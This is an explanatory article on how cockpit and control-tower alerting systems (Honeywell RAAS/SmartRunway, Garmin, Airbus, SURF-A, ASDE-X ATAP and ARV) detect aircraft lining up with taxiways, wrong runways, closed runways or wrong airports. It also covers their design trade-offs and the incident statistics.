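# Cockpit and air traffic control alerts against wrong-surface approaches

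## What a wrong-surface approach is and what an alert must know

In a wrong-surface approach, an aircraft lines up to land on a surface other than the runway the air traffic controller cleared it to use. On 10 August 2018, for example, controllers at Philadelphia International Airport cleared a Gulfstream G-IV business jet to land on runway 35, but its pilots lined up with the parallel taxiway E. Taxiways are the roads aircraft use between runways and the terminal, and four aircraft were on this one. The jet flew over them as its pilots broke off the landing, according to the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee (GAJSC), a US government and industry group.

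Alerting systems in the cockpit and control tower catch some of these errors. Each compares the aircraft's position with a stored map and warns a pilot or a controller when the aircraft seems to be heading for the wrong place. How much this comparison can catch depends on the surface the aircraft has lined up with, because only some errors show up on a map alone.

Final approach is the last straight stretch of an aircraft's descent, in line with the runway. The part of the runway available for landing begins at the threshold, which is marked with a row of painted stripes. The runway's number gives its compass direction in tens of degrees, so runway 35 points roughly towards 350 degrees. Parallel runways lie side by side and usually share a number, with a letter to tell them apart, such as 18L and 18R for left and right. A landing clearance is the controller's permission to land on one named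 runway. The pilot reads it back, which means repeating it over the radio. To go around is to abandon the landing and climb away, usually for another attempt. The pilot can decide to go around, or the controller can order it.

### Four kinds of error

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, defines wrong-surface events broadly. Its definition, reproduced in *Wrong-Surface Events* (2025), an entry in the online aviation safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, covers completed or attempted landings and takeoffs on the wrong runway or on a taxiway, and completed or attempted landings at the wrong airport. For alerting purposes, closed runways need a separate category.

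The wrong-surface errors that make the news involve taxiways. Airline crews landed on taxiways at Newark in 2006, Atlanta in 2009 and Seattle in 2015, all without injuries. In 2017, an Air Canada crew nearly landed on a San Francisco taxiway where four aircraft were waiting. According to Axios' *Safer landings at San Francisco International Airport*, taxiways often run parallel to runways, and pilots who are new to an airport can mistake one for the other. This can happen even though runways have numbers, threshold stripes and aiming points, and different lights at night. Taxiways are not designed for heavy jets to land on, and aircraft about to depart often queue on them.

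In a wrong-runway error, the aircraft approaches an open runway that it has not been cleared to use, whether or not another aircraft has been cleared for it. At Busan in South Korea on 7 September 2019, the crew of a Boeing 737-800 accepted a clearance for runway 18R and landed on 18L. AAIB South Korea's *Final Report B738 (B-1949), Busan South Korea, 7 September 2019* (2021) traces the error to the turn onto final approach, where the captain did not properly balance looking outside with flying by the instruments.

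A closed runway can look usable from the air. Two weeks before the Busan landing, another 737-800 crew, cleared for runway 03L at Hyakuri in Japan, lined up with 03R, which was temporarily closed. They went around at about 100 feet after seeing a vehicle on the runway and the identification painted at its threshold, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Final Report B738 (HL8052) vicinity Hyakuri Japan, 22 August 2019* (2021). The board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2018) describes an Airbus A320 crew's attempt to land on a closed runway at Tokyo International Airport shortly after midnight on 22 December 2016.

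Wrong-airport errors happen where two airfields with similar layouts lie close together. Carswell Field, a military airfield, is about 5.5 miles southwest of Fort Worth Meacham in Texas, and its runway is 4,500 feet longer and 50 feet wider than Meacham's main one. The FAA's *Fort Worth Meacham International Airport (FTW) Arrival Alert* (2024), a notice for pilots, warns that pilots confuse the two airfields. It also warns that pilots landing to the north mix up Meacham's own runways 34 and 35, and that some mistake taxiway A for runway 34. Pilots bound for a single airport can therefore make three of the four errors, and a system that guards against only one of them does not protect pilots from the others.

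### Two questions

An alert can check whether the surface ahead is a runway at all, or whether it is the runway this aircraft is cleared to use.

A system can detect an approach to a taxiway using only a map and the aircraft's position and direction of travel. Controllers do not ordinarily clear aircraft to land on taxiways, so an aircraft about to touch down on one is in the wrong place whatever the controller told its pilots.

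Position and a map cannot settle the second question, however good the map is. Suppose two aircraft fly the same path to runway 18L an hour apart, the first cleared for 18L and the second for 18R. Their positions, tracks and maps are identical, yet only the second needs an alert. A test that uses only position and map gives the same result for both, so it must be wrong about one of them. The two aircraft differ in their intended runway, which is the runway the controller cleared the aircraft to use or the one the crew entered in the flight management system, the computer that holds the planned route.

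Closed runways and wrong airports fall in between, as the table shows. In both cases the surface is a runway, so a test that only distinguishes runways from taxiways misses the error. The alert also needs to know which runways are closed or where the flight is going, but this information is less specific than a clearance. A list of current closures applies to every arrival, and most flights keep the same destination, whereas the assigned runway may change minutes before landing.

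| Surface the aircraft lines up with | Is it a runway? | Data an alert needs |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiway | No | Position, map |
| Closed runway | Yes, but out of use | Position, map, current closures |
| Another open runway at the right airport | Yes | Position, map, intended runway |
| Runway at the wrong airport | Yes | Position, map of both airports, destination |

The errors can overlap. At Hyakuri the runway was both closed and the wrong one, so either a closure list or knowledge of the clearance would have exposed the mistake.

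Approach Runway Verification (ARV), a tower alerting function, combines these questions. It is part of STARS, the radar display system that US controllers use around airports. The FAA's *Surface Safety Portfolio* describes ARV as addressing cases where the controller clears an aircraft to a specific runway and the pilot may believe the alignment is right while heading for an adjacent runway or a taxiway. The FAA's *National Runway Safety Plan 2024-2026* describes how ARV decides when to alert. If an arriving aircraft settles into an alert zone, ARV raises an alert immediately. If it settles into the normal zone for a runway, ARV uses flight data to check whether the runway is open, and then whether it is the correct runway for that aircraft. ARV raises an alert if either check fails.

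An airport may have only some of these checks. The FAA's *Approach Runway Verification*, an information sheet for airports with the system, lists protections for closed runways, taxiways and wrong airports, but not for wrong runways. At an airport with only those three, a pilot who lined up with the open parallel runway would get no help from ARV, even if the system was working as designed.

### The chain every system shares

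Cockpit and tower systems differ a good deal in equipment, but all of them depend on the same five links.

An alert needs a source for the aircraft's position and a map. Cockpit systems normally get the position from the aircraft's own satellite navigation. Tower systems use radar and other sensors, often together with Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B), in which an aircraft transmits its own position. The map is a stored set of coordinates for runways and, in some systems, taxiways.

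The third link is the alignment test, the calculation of whether the aircraft's position and track match a given runway or taxiway. Usually the designer draws a runway envelope, a zone around a runway and its approach path, and counts an aircraft as aligned while it flies inside the zone in roughly the right direction. The test is a prediction, since the aircraft may still turn. Testing later avoids alerts about pilots who were about to correct themselves, but it leaves less time to react. An airliner flying at 140 knots covers its last nautical mile in about 26 seconds.

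The system then issues the alert, as a voice or a message in the cockpit, or as a sound and a display in the tower. None of these systems flies the aircraft away from the taxiway, so the pilot has to hear a cockpit alert, believe it and act. A tower alert takes more steps, because the controller must work out what is wrong and then tell the pilot by radio.

Later steps cannot make up for an error in an earlier one. If the map is outdated, a correct alignment test gives a wrong answer with no sign that it is wrong. Even a correct alert has no effect unless someone acts on it.

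### How often it happens

The newest FAA count that separates wrong-surface events from other runway errors covers October 2016 to December 2022. It contains 1,641 approaches and landings, about five a week, and 326 departures. GAJSC reports that general aviation (broadly, civil flying outside the airlines and charter companies) accounted for 83 percent of the approaches and landings. Airlines have the problem too, at a low rate. SKYbrary cites an International Air Transport Association review that found 164 usable reports of incorrect line-ups, about one for every 156,088 flights. More recent US totals do not isolate these events. For example, AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* covers runway incursions, meaning the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway's protected area. Healey, Debban and colleagues (2026) note in a report for the FAA that this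 category includes wrong-runway landings. By its wording, however, it would exclude a flight like the one at Philadelphia, which threatened a taxiway and never touched a runway.

Most of these errors happen when pilots can see well. According to an information card from the US controllers' union, NATCA (2021), 87 percent of wrong-surface arrivals happen in daylight and 97 percent in visibility of three miles or more. Better visibility will therefore not remove the problem, though these figures do not show that good weather is dangerous, since small aircraft do most of their flying in it. Better radio exchanges will not remove it on their own either. The FAA's *Arrival Alert Notices (AANs)* (2024) reports that in most cases the pilot had read back the correct clearance but still lined up with the wrong surface.

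### What the misalignment study found

The most detailed public account of what causes wrong-surface approaches in airline flying is the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Misalignment Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team Final Report* (2021). Analysts from airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA reviewed mandatory and voluntary reports from July 2015 to October 2017, mostly from US airlines and general aviation operators, and sorted the contributing factors into a common scheme.

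Wrong-runway approaches made up the majority of the reported events and tended to be less severe than the other kinds. A later GAJSC study of 2,786 reports produced a similar ranking, with wrong-runway approaches first, followed by wrong-runway landings, wrong-airport approaches, wrong-airport landings and taxiway landings. An alert that checks only whether the surface is a runway helps prevent taxiway landings, which are rare but can put a landing jet on top of a queue of others. It does not catch wrong-runway approaches, the error that pilots report most.

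About 80 percent of the reports in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's data listed pilot error and pilot human factors among the causes. The leading errors were wrong entries in the flight management computer, failure to monitor or cross-check, and deviation from instructions or procedures. Wrong entries can also undermine any alert that takes the intended runway from that computer. The leading human factor was expectation bias, in which a pilot who expects a certain runway tends to see it, followed by task saturation and distraction. Misalignments often occurred when a controller changed the runway after assigning it, when the assigned runway differed from the one the crew had briefed, or when one pilot changed the computer's settings without coordinating with the other.

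Parallel runways come up throughout the study, although the team did not track them as a separate factor. The FAA put their share of incidents at about 75 percent in 2018, according to AVweb's *FAA Warns Against Wrong-Surface Landings*. The team's explanation is that the paths to two parallel runways nearly coincide, which makes the error hard to spot early, while approaches to runways that point in different directions may be miles apart.

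If two runways have thresholds close together and directions 30 degrees apart, their approach paths are about 2.6 nautical miles apart at five miles out, and a glance at a radar screen is enough to tell which one an aircraft is on. If two runways are parallel, with centrelines 750 feet apart and thresholds side by side, the thresholds differ in direction by only about 1.4 degrees when seen from five miles out (750 feet divided by 30,380 feet, converted from radians). The paths stay 750 feet apart all the way down, so a sideways position error of more than 375 feet can place an aircraft nearer to the wrong centreline. The FAA's safety team tells pilots that controllers also cannot always confirm by eye which of two close parallel runways a pilot has lined up with.

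The team considered three types of cockpit technology in response: displays that improve the crew's general awareness, spoken advisories that name the runway the aircraft is aligned with, and alerts that call for corrective action. An advisory system does not need to store the intended runway, because the pilot already knows it and can compare it with the one named. A pilot who has read back "one eight right" and then hears "one eight left" can notice the error if he or she is listening.

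Voluntary reports depend on the reporting culture of each operator and region, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team warned that its rates do not necessarily reflect how often misalignments occur. A pilot who notices the mistake three miles out and moves across to the correct runway may never file a report. The team's findings on causes are more reliable than its rates, because it checked them against mandatory reports from November 2017 to February 2019 and saw no difference large enough to justify a fuller analysis. The main data also predate the first tower system for predicting taxiway landings, which the FAA introduced at Seattle in 2018.

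Official counts are also inconsistent. For fiscal years 2016 to 2018, SKYbrary gives 557 approaches and landings plus 464 departures. *Finding a Solution to Wrong-Surface Runway Events* (2018), an Experimental Aircraft Association account of an FAA safety summit, gives a total of 596 for the same years, including takeoffs, with about half of the events completed. The summit took place in August, before fiscal year 2018 ended, but a few missing weeks cannot explain a gap of more than 400. The 464 departures are also hard to reconcile with the FAA's later figure of 326 for a period twice as long. The agency's runway safety plan for 2024 to 2026 lists validating wrong-surface events as work still to be done.

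## Cockpit alerts: testing the aircraft's position against stored runways

A cockpit alert reaches the pilot without passing through a controller. Honeywell, a US maker of aircraft electronics, sells one of the earliest such systems, the Runway Awareness and Advisory System (RAAS), and its successor, SmartRunway. Both compare the aircraft's satellite-derived position with a stored list of runways. Neither stores taxiways or clearances, which explains most of what they miss.

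RAAS is software that runs in the Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS), the Honeywell computer that warns crews who are about to fly into the ground. David Learmount wrote in Flight International in 2002 that the planned product would name the runway ahead aloud at about 750 feet on final approach, and would sound an "on taxiway" alert if a crew began to take off from a taxiway. He mentioned no alert for landing on one. According to Honeywell Aerospace's *SURF-A Adds Critical Runway Safety Protection*, the company introduced RAAS in 2004 and developed it into a wider product family, including SmartRunway, five years later. That later software added the taxiway-landing caution, so an aircraft with only the original RAAS cannot warn its crew about a taxiway landing.

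Honeywell's *Mark V and Mark VII EGPWS Pilot's Guide* (2011) lists the main inputs as satellite position, heading, groundspeed and the runway database. The approach functions also use height and track (the aircraft's direction of travel over the ground). RAAS does not work without satellite navigation. The EGPWS airport database covers runways of at least 3,500 feet, and RAAS works only at airports that Honeywell has validated for it. According to the guide, the system has no information on taxiway locations, runway closures, other traffic, the pilot's intentions or the controller's clearance.

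### How RAAS names the runway ahead

During the descent, the computer compares the aircraft's position and track with the stored runways. It plays a callout when a runway meets four conditions:

- The aircraft is between 750 and 300 feet above the airfield.
- It is within about three nautical miles of the runway's approach end.
- Its track is within 20 degrees of the runway's direction.
- Its sideways distance from the runway's centreline is no more than about 200 feet plus the runway's width.

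The message is "Approaching" followed by the runway's identifier, as in "Approaching three-four left". It plays once for each alignment. If the pilot then sidesteps to another runway and the aircraft meets the conditions again, the message plays again with the new runway's identifier. If two runways qualify at once, the message is "Approaching runways".

The direction condition cannot distinguish parallel surfaces because they all point the same way, so only sideways distance can separate them. For a runway 150 feet wide, the callout zone reaches 350 feet either side of the centreline. If two such runways have centrelines 750 feet apart, there is a 50-foot gap between their zones, and the computer can always name one runway or neither. At a spacing of 600 feet, the zones overlap in a strip 100 feet wide, halfway between the runways, and an aircraft in that strip gets the ambiguous message.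 The computer can still name the runway if the aircraft is on either centreline.

The callout zone is wide enough to include some taxiways beside the runway. Suppose a taxiway's centreline is 300 feet from that of a 150-foot-wide runway. An aircraft flying accurately towards the taxiway is then 50 feet inside the runway's callout zone, so the crew hears the runway's name. If that is the runway they were cleared to use, as it may well be, the callout would reinforce the pilots' mistaken belief that they are lined up with it. If the taxiway is 400 feet away, the aircraft is 50 feet outside the zone and the crew hears no callout. The guide's 200-foot figure is approximate, so the real boundary may be somewhat closer or farther out.

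RAAS withholds or delays the callout in several situations. It suppresses the callout between 550 and 450 feet to avoid a clash with the standard 500-foot height callout. Airlines can choose a band of 450 to 350 feet for Airbus aircraft, which have a callout at 400 feet. If the aircraft lines up with a runway inside the suppressed band, RAAS delays the message until the aircraft has descended below the band. RAAS makes no callout below 300 feet because Honeywell wanted to avoid distracting a busy crew. A pilot who swings from the correct runway to its parallel at 280 feet therefore gets no message naming the new runway. All other EGPWS alerts, including height callouts, take priority over the RAAS callout.

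An airline can also have the callout switched off at installation, and some cockpits have a switch that silences every RAAS message. On most aircraft, the crew gets no warning if RAAS fails in flight, because the failure shows up only in a self-test on the ground. A pilot who hears nothing on approach therefore cannot tell whether the aircraft is heading for a taxiway or the function is off.

An optional addition to the callout catches some wrong-runway and wrong-airport errors by flagging short runways. The airline sets a nominal landing length for each aircraft type. If the runway ahead is shorter, the callout adds its length, as in "Approaching three-four right, three-thousand available". A further option adds "Caution short runway, short runway" between 450 and 300 feet. Neither option needs clearance data, but both work only when the wrong runway is too short. They would not help pilots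 bound for Fort Worth Meacham who line up with Carswell Field, because Carswell's runway is longer.

### The taxiway-landing caution

To detect taxiway landings, SmartRunway reverses the test and alerts when the aircraft is low and no runway matches. According to Honeywell, the aircraft must be airborne, between 250 and 150 feet above the ground, not aligned with a runway, and not climbing faster than 450 feet per minute. The message is "Caution taxiway, caution taxiway". An aircraft on a normal descent at 140 knots passes through that height band in about eight seconds.

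The climb condition prevents the caution from sounding when the crew is already going around. After the caution sounds, the function re-arms when the aircraft passes 400 feet, so a second landing attempt has the same protection as the first. According to the guide, crews should confirm their position and go around if appropriate.

Because the database contains no taxiways, "taxiway" in this message means only that there is no stored runway at that position. A road, a strip of grass beside the runway, or a real runway missing from the database would produce the same words. The guide acknowledges that the corresponding take-off alert sounds when a crew takes off from a newly built runway that Honeywell has not yet added. This is a false alert, meaning one caused by faulty data or software. A nuisance alert works as designed but concerns something known or harmless, such as an authorised landing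 on a taxiway. Airports occasionally authorise these landings while the runway is under repair, and the guide advises crews to brief themselves to expect the caution.

The guide attaches no number to "not aligned" for this caution. A Honeywell patent gives some candidates.

### The algorithm in the patent

Conner and Khatwa (2015), in *Airborne advisory for inadvertent approach to taxiway*, describe a loop that their employer filed for patent in 2006. The computer reads the aircraft's height and, once the aircraft is below a set height (200 feet in one version), compares its position with a runway envelope. If the aircraft is inside the envelope, the loop starts again. If it is outside, the computer issues an indication, such as the voice message "Approaching taxiway".

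The patent refers to the envelope of "a predetermined runway" and cites two earlier patents on selecting a runway automatically. At an airport with several runways, the system has to check that the aircraft is outside every runway envelope before issuing the "Approaching taxiway" alert, because an aircraft inside any one of them is heading for a runway.

Conner and Khatwa give two main envelope sizes. The narrower is twice as wide as the runway and extends one nautical mile from the runway's approach end. The wider is twice the runway's width plus 400 feet and extends three nautical miles. They also draw an envelope that narrows towards the runway, which would allow a larger sideways offset early in the approach than late.

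Half the width of the wider envelope is the runway's width plus 200 feet, which is also the sideways limit that the pilot's guide gives for the "approaching" callout. The three-mile length matches too. The dimensions probably come from RAAS, since the patent says the envelope may be compatible with RAAS envelopes. The taxiway caution in service may not use them, because a patent describes what its owner wants to protect, and this one allows an envelope of any size or shape. The product also differs from the 200-foot embodiment in its height band and its wording.

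### How much position error the envelopes tolerate

For a runway 150 feet wide, the narrower envelope is 300 feet across and reaches 150 feet either side of the runway centreline. The wider one is 700 feet across and reaches 350 feet either side. If the centreline of a parallel taxiway is 400 feet from the runway's, an aircraft on the taxiway centreline is 250 feet outside the narrower envelope and 50 feet outside the wider one.

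Those margins are the largest sideways errors the measured position can have before the test misses the taxiway approach. Only errors towards the runway can cause a miss, because errors away from it put the measured position even further outside the envelope.

| Position error towards the runway | Measured distance from runway centreline | Narrower envelope (150 ft each side) | Wider envelope (350 ft each side) |
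|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 ft | Alert | Alert |
| 40 ft | 360 ft | Alert | Alert |
| 60 ft | 340 ft | Alert | No alert |
| 240 ft | 160 ft | Alert | No alert |
| 260 ft | 140 ft | No alert | No alert |

Errors in the stored runway coordinates have the same effect as errors in the aircraft's position, so an outdated database and interference with satellite navigation can both use up the margin. Normal variation in flying can also use it up. If the aircraft is 30 feet to the runway side of the taxiway centreline, only 20 feet of the wider envelope's margin remains.

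The narrower envelope is more prone to false alerts during normal landings. If an aircraft is correctly on the runway centreline, an error of more than 150 feet in either direction puts its measured position outside the narrower envelope and triggers a false alert. With the wider envelope, the error must exceed 350 feet. In general, if the centrelines are a distance *d* apart and the envelope reaches a distance *h* from the runway centreline, the margin against a missed taxiway approach is *d − h* and the margin against a false alert is *h*. These add up to *d*, so widening the envelope increases the margin against a false alert and reduces the margin against a missed taxiway approach by the same amount.

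There is a good case for designing the test mainly to avoid false alerts, because nearly every approach is to the right surface. SKYbrary cites an airline rate of one incorrect line-up in about 156,088 flights. At that rate, a system that gave a false alert on one flight in 10,000 would produce about 16 false alerts for every incorrect line-up, and taxiway approaches are only a small part of those line-ups. The drawback of a wide envelope is that it can miss taxiway approaches at airports where the taxiway is close to the runway. At a separation of 300 feet, an aircraft on the taxiway centreline is 50 feet inside the wider envelope, so the test gives no alert even with a perfect position and a perfect map.

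Conner and Khatwa also describe a variant that stores taxiways instead of runways and alerts when the aircraft is inside a taxiway envelope, which is twice the taxiway's width and one nautical mile long. For a taxiway 75 feet wide, the envelope reaches 75 feet either side of the centreline, so an error of more than 75 feet in either direction would prevent the alert. But a runway missing from the database would no longer cause a false alert. The variant also needs accurate coordinates for every taxiway, and it would give no alert for an approach to a road. The version of SmartRunway described in the 2011 pilot's guide could not use this variant because it had no taxiway data.

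### Why a parallel runway triggers no caution

An aircraft cleared for runway 18R but lined up with 18L is on the centreline of a stored runway, with a margin of 150 or 350 feet on each side, depending on the envelope. The computer has no record of the intended runway, so it finds a match and gives no caution at any point before touchdown.

The remaining message is the routine callout, "Approaching one-eight left", an advisory that the pilot has to compare with the clearance. A caution sounds only when the computer has made the comparison itself and found a problem. On a suitably equipped aircraft, an approach like the one at Busan in 2019, where the crew accepted 18R and landed on 18L, would produce a correct and useful advisory if the crew lined up above 300 feet.

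US certification rules for large aircraft grade alerts by urgency. A warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response, a caution requires immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory requires awareness and possibly a response. RAAS's "approaching" callout requires less than any of these on most flights, because it plays on ordinary approaches where the crew has nothing to correct. The Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2024), written by an advisory group to the FAA, recommends equipment that will "notify or alert" crews about wrong surfaces. It states that these functions need not meet the formal definition of an alert, so they could include callouts like RAAS's.

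Honeywell made the approach callout sound and look different from a caution. By default, the callout is 6 decibels quieter than EGPWS cautions and warnings. If an airline has also chosen text messages, the callout appears in green, as "APP 34L", and the taxiway caution in amber.

An advisory is rarely false, since it usually names the runway that is ahead. Its weakness is that pilots hear the expected name landing after landing and then have to notice the one that differs, perhaps by a single word. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team found expectation bias to be the leading human factor in misalignments, and this bias could affect what pilots hear as well as what they see.

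The advisory can also sound correct when the crew has made an error. RAAS announces a closed runway the same way it announces an open one, so a crew that missed the closure notice hears the runway name it expects. The callout also doesn't name the airport, so it matches the clearance if a pilot lines up with a runway of the same number at the wrong airport.

### Garmin, Airbus, Boeing and Collins

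Other makers' taxiway alerts work in much the same way. Garmin's *Taxiway Landing* (2026), a page from one of the company's manuals, describes an alert that triggers when the aircraft is on final approach, below 250 feet above the ground, within one nautical mile of the runway threshold and not aligned with a runway. The system plays a voice message and displays the destination airport's identifier and the text "Approaching TWY".

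Garmin's upper height limit is the same as Honeywell's. The page lists no lower limit, whereas Honeywell's is 150 feet, and Garmin uses distance from the threshold instead of climb rate. On a standard three-degree descent that crosses the threshold at 50 feet, an aircraft is about 370 feet up at one nautical mile out, so it meets the distance condition well before it descends to 250 feet. The distance limit matters mainly for aircraft that are unusually low further out, where it prevents an alert. As with Honeywell's caution, an aircraft lined up with the wrong runway passes the test.

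*Landing Surveillance*, a product page from Airbus's flight operations software company NAVBLUE, describes a more ambitious function, the Taxiway Landing Monitor, which is derived from Honeywell's SmartLanding technology. It issues a warning rather than a caution when the aircraft approaches a taxiway or a "non-operational runway". The runway warning would cover at least some closed runways, but only if the aircraft carried data on which runways were out of use, and NAVBLUE does not explain where that data would come from. ATC Network's *EASA certifies new Altimeter Setting Monitor function on A320 Family* says more simply that the monitor is triggered when the aircraft is below a minimum altitude and not lined up with a runway.

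It is unclear whether the monitor ever entered service. In both descriptions, it was planned for the release after the one that European regulators certified in 2019. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026), a brochure of safety upgrades for airlines, includes functions against runway overruns and take-off errors but not the taxiway monitor. The brochure covers only some upgrades, so the omission is weak evidence that the monitor never entered service.

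The second version of Airbus's Takeoff Surveillance function checks that the aircraft is on the runway the crew means to use for take-off. Airbus introduced it on the A350 in 2018 and now offers it on the A320 family and A330. The Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee lists a similar alert, worded "Runway Disagree", which compares the aircraft's position with the runway programmed for take-off. An equivalent for landing would address the parallel-runway problem directly, as long as the crew had entered the right runway. A US patent, *Method and Computing System for Identifying Incorrect Aircraft Alignment*, describes a landing version that detects when an aircraft is aligned with the wrong surface, so that an alert can prompt a move to the intended runway. Like Honeywell's patent, it is not evidence that anyone has built the system.

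Honeywell offers its alerting software as an EGPWS option for most Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and names Alaska Airlines, Southwest and Ryanair among the airlines that have adopted parts of the product family (Honeywell Aerospace, *SmartRunway and SmartLanding*). According to The Star's *Airport runway close calls spur hopes for wider adoption of cockpit alert* (2025), Boeing and Airbus were also working on runway-safety alerts for their own aircraft. Collins Aerospace's documented wrong-surface product, Approach Runway Verification, alerts controllers rather than pilots, according to its parent company RTX (2024).

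### SURF-A warns of traffic

Honeywell's newest runway product, SURF-A (Surface Alerts), is easy to confuse with SmartRunway because both run in the EGPWS computer, but it addresses a different danger. AIN's *Honeywell Expands Runway Safety Toolset with Surf-A* (2026) reports that Honeywell assigns alignment with the wrong surface to the SmartRunway and SmartLanding family, and runway incursions to SURF-A.

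SURF-A uses the aircraft's satellite position, an airport map and the positions that other aircraft transmit through ADS-B to predict whether another aircraft on, entering or crossing the runway could cause a collision. AVweb's *Honeywell Nears Certification for New Runway Incursion Alert System* describes two spoken alerts, 30 and 15 seconds before a possible collision. *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the cockpit display shows "Traffic on runway". A related version, SURF-IA, adds a map of nearby traffic. In 2026 Honeywell Aerospace expected certification on the Boeing 757 and two generations of the 737 by the end of the year.

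SmartRunway gives no caution when an aircraft is on a correct approach to an occupied runway, because the alignment is fine. SURF-A is meant for that case, but it gives no alert when an aircraft is lined up with an empty parallel runway, because there is nothing to hit. If the parallel runway is occupied, SURF-A may alert the pilots to the other aircraft, and they may then discover their own mistake. This works only if the other aircraft is transmitting its position.

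Honeywell's description of SURF-A covers conflicts on runways, so it doesn't include a taxiway with aircraft queuing on it, as at Philadelphia in 2018. In that situation the crew would depend on SmartRunway's caution, which they would get only if the airline had bought and enabled it and the taxiway was far enough from the runway to be outside the envelope.

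## Tower alerts: tracking arrivals against taxiways and assigned runways

A tower alert can help even when an aircraft carries no alerting equipment, because sensors on the ground track the arrival and the warning goes to the controller. US towers use two such functions. ASDE-X Taxiway Arrival Prediction (ATAP) runs at large airports that already track traffic on their runways and taxiways, and detects only approaches to taxiways. Approach Runway Verification (ARV) runs on terminal radar data and can also detect approaches to other wrong surfaces.

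### One track from several sensors

ATAP is an addition to two surveillance systems, Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X (ASDE-X) and the similar Airport Surface Surveillance Capability (ASSC). Both give controllers a map of aircraft and vehicles on the airport, and of aircraft within a few miles on approach or departure. The FAA's *Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X (ASDE-X)* lists five sources of data:

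- Surface radar, on the tower or elsewhere on the airport, detects anything that reflects radio waves, including a truck with no transmitter.
- Multilateration receivers around the airport locate an aircraft by comparing the times at which its transponder signal reaches each of them. A transponder is the radio that replies to radar with an identifying code and usually the aircraft's altitude.
- Airport surveillance radar follows aircraft in the surrounding airspace.
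- ADS-B receivers pick up the position that each equipped aircraft transmits.
- The terminal automation system supplies flight plans, which link a track to a particular flight.

ASSC combines the same kinds of data, according to the FAA's *ADS-B Airport Surface Surveillance Capability (ASSC)*.

Multilateration locates an aircraft by comparing when its signal reaches different receivers. If the signal reaches receiver A later than receiver B, the aircraft is farther from A than from B by the speed of light multiplied by the time difference. Radio waves travel about 0.98 feet in a nanosecond, so a difference of 100 nanoseconds means the aircraft is about 98 feet closer to B. Every point with that difference lies on a hyperbola. A second pair of receivers gives a second hyperbola, and the aircraft is where the two cross.

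The calculation assumes that each signal travelled in a straight line. If a signal reaches one receiver only by bouncing off a hangar, and the detour adds 300 feet, it arrives about 305 nanoseconds late, which shifts the computed position. *Surveillance Improvement Algorithms for Airport Surface Detection Equipment Model X (ASDE-X)* (Gertz and Grappel, 2007), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describes such reflections, called multipath, as a source of false positions.

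The software then works out which reports come from the same object and fuses them into a track, an estimate of the object's position and velocity that it updates with each new report. In the version that Gertz and Grappel studied, a report on a tracked aircraft contained a track number, a smoothed position and velocity, the time, and the raw data from the sensor that produced it.

An earlier Lincoln Laboratory patent by Kastner, Eggert and colleagues, *Airport surface safety logic*, describes the radar processing. The software removes the fixed background from the radar picture, picks out objects by their shape, discards those caused by reflections, and tracks the rest. It fuses targets from different sensors only in designated areas and has a separate process for undoing a fusion.

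Combining several sensors makes up for some of the weaknesses of each. Surface radar can detect an aircraft whose transponder has failed, but heavy rain can produce many false targets. ADS-B doesn't rely on radar echoes, but it transmits the position computed by the aircraft's own navigation system, even if that position is wrong.

### Why the original safety logic missed taxiway landings

The safety logic in ASDE-X and ASSC predicts the paths of aircraft landing and taking off and of vehicles on runways, and it sounds an alert when it projects a collision, according to the FAA's *Section 7. Safety Logic Systems Operations Supervisor/CIC Procedures*. According to SKYbrary's *Airport Surface Detection Equipment, Model X (ASDE-X)*, it tests both the current and projected positions of tracked objects, and the alert gives the controller the identity and location of the aircraft involved.

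The simplest projection assumes that an object keeps its speed and direction, so its future position is its current position plus velocity multiplied by time. An aircraft two nautical miles from the threshold at 140 knots would arrive in about 51 seconds. If a truck is on the runway and its track does not suggest it will leave before then, an alert is justified. A working system must also allow for aircraft that slow down, turn off or go around.

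Like SURF-A in the cockpit, a test for runway collisions can miss a taxiway landing, whether the taxiway is empty or full of queuing aircraft. Detecting the error requires checking whether the arriving aircraft is lined up with the taxiway.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, asked for such a test in 2011, two years after the taxiway landing at Atlanta. AJOT's *FAA Takes Advice It Had Rejected So Jets Don’t Miss Runways* (2017) reports that the maker of ASDE-X, now Saab Sensis, had told investigators the system could detect a possible taxiway landing at Atlanta up to 0.75 miles from the airport. The FAA declined to study the idea. Its administrator, Randolph Babbitt, wrote that a taxiway warning would make the system worse at its main job of preventing runway collisions. The NTSB replied that the FAA could not assume this without carrying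 out the review.

Babbitt's concern was reasonable in principle, since a controller who has heard several false taxiway alerts may react more slowly to a real runway conflict. But the FAA had no measurements showing that this would happen. It returned to the idea after the 2015 taxiway landing at Seattle, and in 2017 it said that better software for tracking arrivals had helped make the upgrade possible. ATAP was first installed at Seattle in 2018.

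### How ATAP decides to alert

The fullest public description of ATAP's settings concerns Honolulu. FAASTeam's *New HNL ASDE-X Function 15 DEC 2020* (2020), a notice to pilots from the FAA's safety team, gives conditions that amount to the following sequence:

1. ASDE-X tracks an arriving aeroplane or helicopter.
2. The aircraft is at 3,000 feet or below.
3. It is inside a taxiway alert region.
4. It lines up with a protected taxiway.
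5. It stays lined up for 20 seconds or longer.
6. An alarm sounds in the tower, and the controller must order a go-around.

The word "protected" implies that the alerts cover only selected taxiways, so an approach to any other would produce no alert. The notice does not give the shape or length of the alert region.

The height limit probably excludes very few real approaches. An aircraft on a standard three-degree descent is about nine nautical miles from the runway at 3,000 feet, and ASDE-X covers approach paths only within a few miles of the airport. The limit would mainly exclude aircraft passing overhead.

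The 20-second requirement filters out aircraft that only cross the line of the taxiway on their way to the runway. An aircraft crossing that line at 140 knots and a 30-degree angle moves sideways at about 118 feet per second, so it would pass through a strip 200 feet wide in less than two seconds.

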